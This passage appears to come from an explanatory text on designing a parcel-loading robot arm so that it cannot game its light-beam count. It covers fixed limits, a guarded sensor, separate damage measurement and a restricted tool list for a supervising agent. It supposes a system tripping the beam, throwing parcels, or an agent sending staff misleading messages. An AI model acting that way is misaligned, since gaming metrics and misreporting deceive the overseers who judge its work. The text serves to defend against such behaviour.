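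A company can recover some of the useful new methods that an allow-list excludes by letting a planner or a learning robot search for them in simulation. People then review the results and add the good ones to the list. If the reviewers can't see why a method works, they can try it on a few hundred parcels and measure everything they care about. A method like AlphaGo's Move 37 might pass such a trial even if every reviewer would have rejected it on paper. Reviewing and testing each new method takes staff time, and trials aren't suitable if one bad attempt could injure someone.

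Letting a system choose its own method is most useful for decisions where the score covers nearly everything that matters and mistakes are easy to reverse, and most dangerous where the score leaves out a serious harm.

### Settling the parcel cell

In the loading bay, for example, the company wants parcels placed on the belt undamaged and one at a time, but its light beam only counts them. The engineer could divide the arm's decisions as follows.

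| Decision | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and reach near people | Fixed limits and a filter | The count ignores injuries |
| Height and speed of release | Fixed limits | The count rewards throwing |
| Release onto an occupied belt | Forbidden | The count ignores jams |
| Access to the light beam | Blocked by a guard | The gripper could trip the beam |
| Order of the parcels | Open | Any safe order empties the trailer |
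| Grip and path | Open within the limits | Parcels vary too much to list |

Suppose the company earns €0.30 for each parcel moved and loses €25 for each one damaged. The rates below are invented.

| Design | Parcels per hour | Damaged | Result per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order and one standard grip | 450 | 0.2% | €112.50 |
| Order, grip and path open within the limits | 560 | 0.2% | €140.00 |
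| Everything open | 680 | 2% | −€136.00 |

The last design scores best on the light beam but loses money. Fixing everything is safe but earns €27.50 an hour less than the middle design.

The engineer can't know the damage rates in advance, so she has to measure them separately. If staff open 300 random parcels, they should find about six damaged if the rate is 2%, and usually none or one if it is 0.2%. That difference is enough to reject the last design. Telling 0.2% from 0.4% would take several thousand parcels, so small differences in damage may not be worth measuring.

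She should also count the distinct parcels that reach the sorting hall undamaged, using their labels. If the beam count rises from 450 to 560 an hour while the sorting-hall count rises only from 449 to 471, the gains are 110 and 22, so only a fifth of the apparent improvement is real. She would then look for double counts and parcels falling off the belt. She should keep the damage figures and the sorting-hall count out of the arm's reward, because she needs them to judge the policy afterwards.

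Step-by-step approval is probably not worth the effort for this arm. With the beam behind a guard and throwing ruled out, few multi-step exploits remain, and judging every movement would take far more work than opening 300 parcels.

If a task agent directs the arm, the engineer can give the agent its own allow-list, which lets it assign arms to trailers, reorder the queue and message the staff. It has no tool for switching off the damage check or editing the maintenance schedule, and the belt's control software rejects any speed outside a set range. The agent can still send the staff a misleading message, so someone should occasionally compare its messages with the camera counts.

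The engineer has to revisit these decisions whenever the equipment changes, because a new gripper or a new tool for the agent can provide a way around a limit that used to work.
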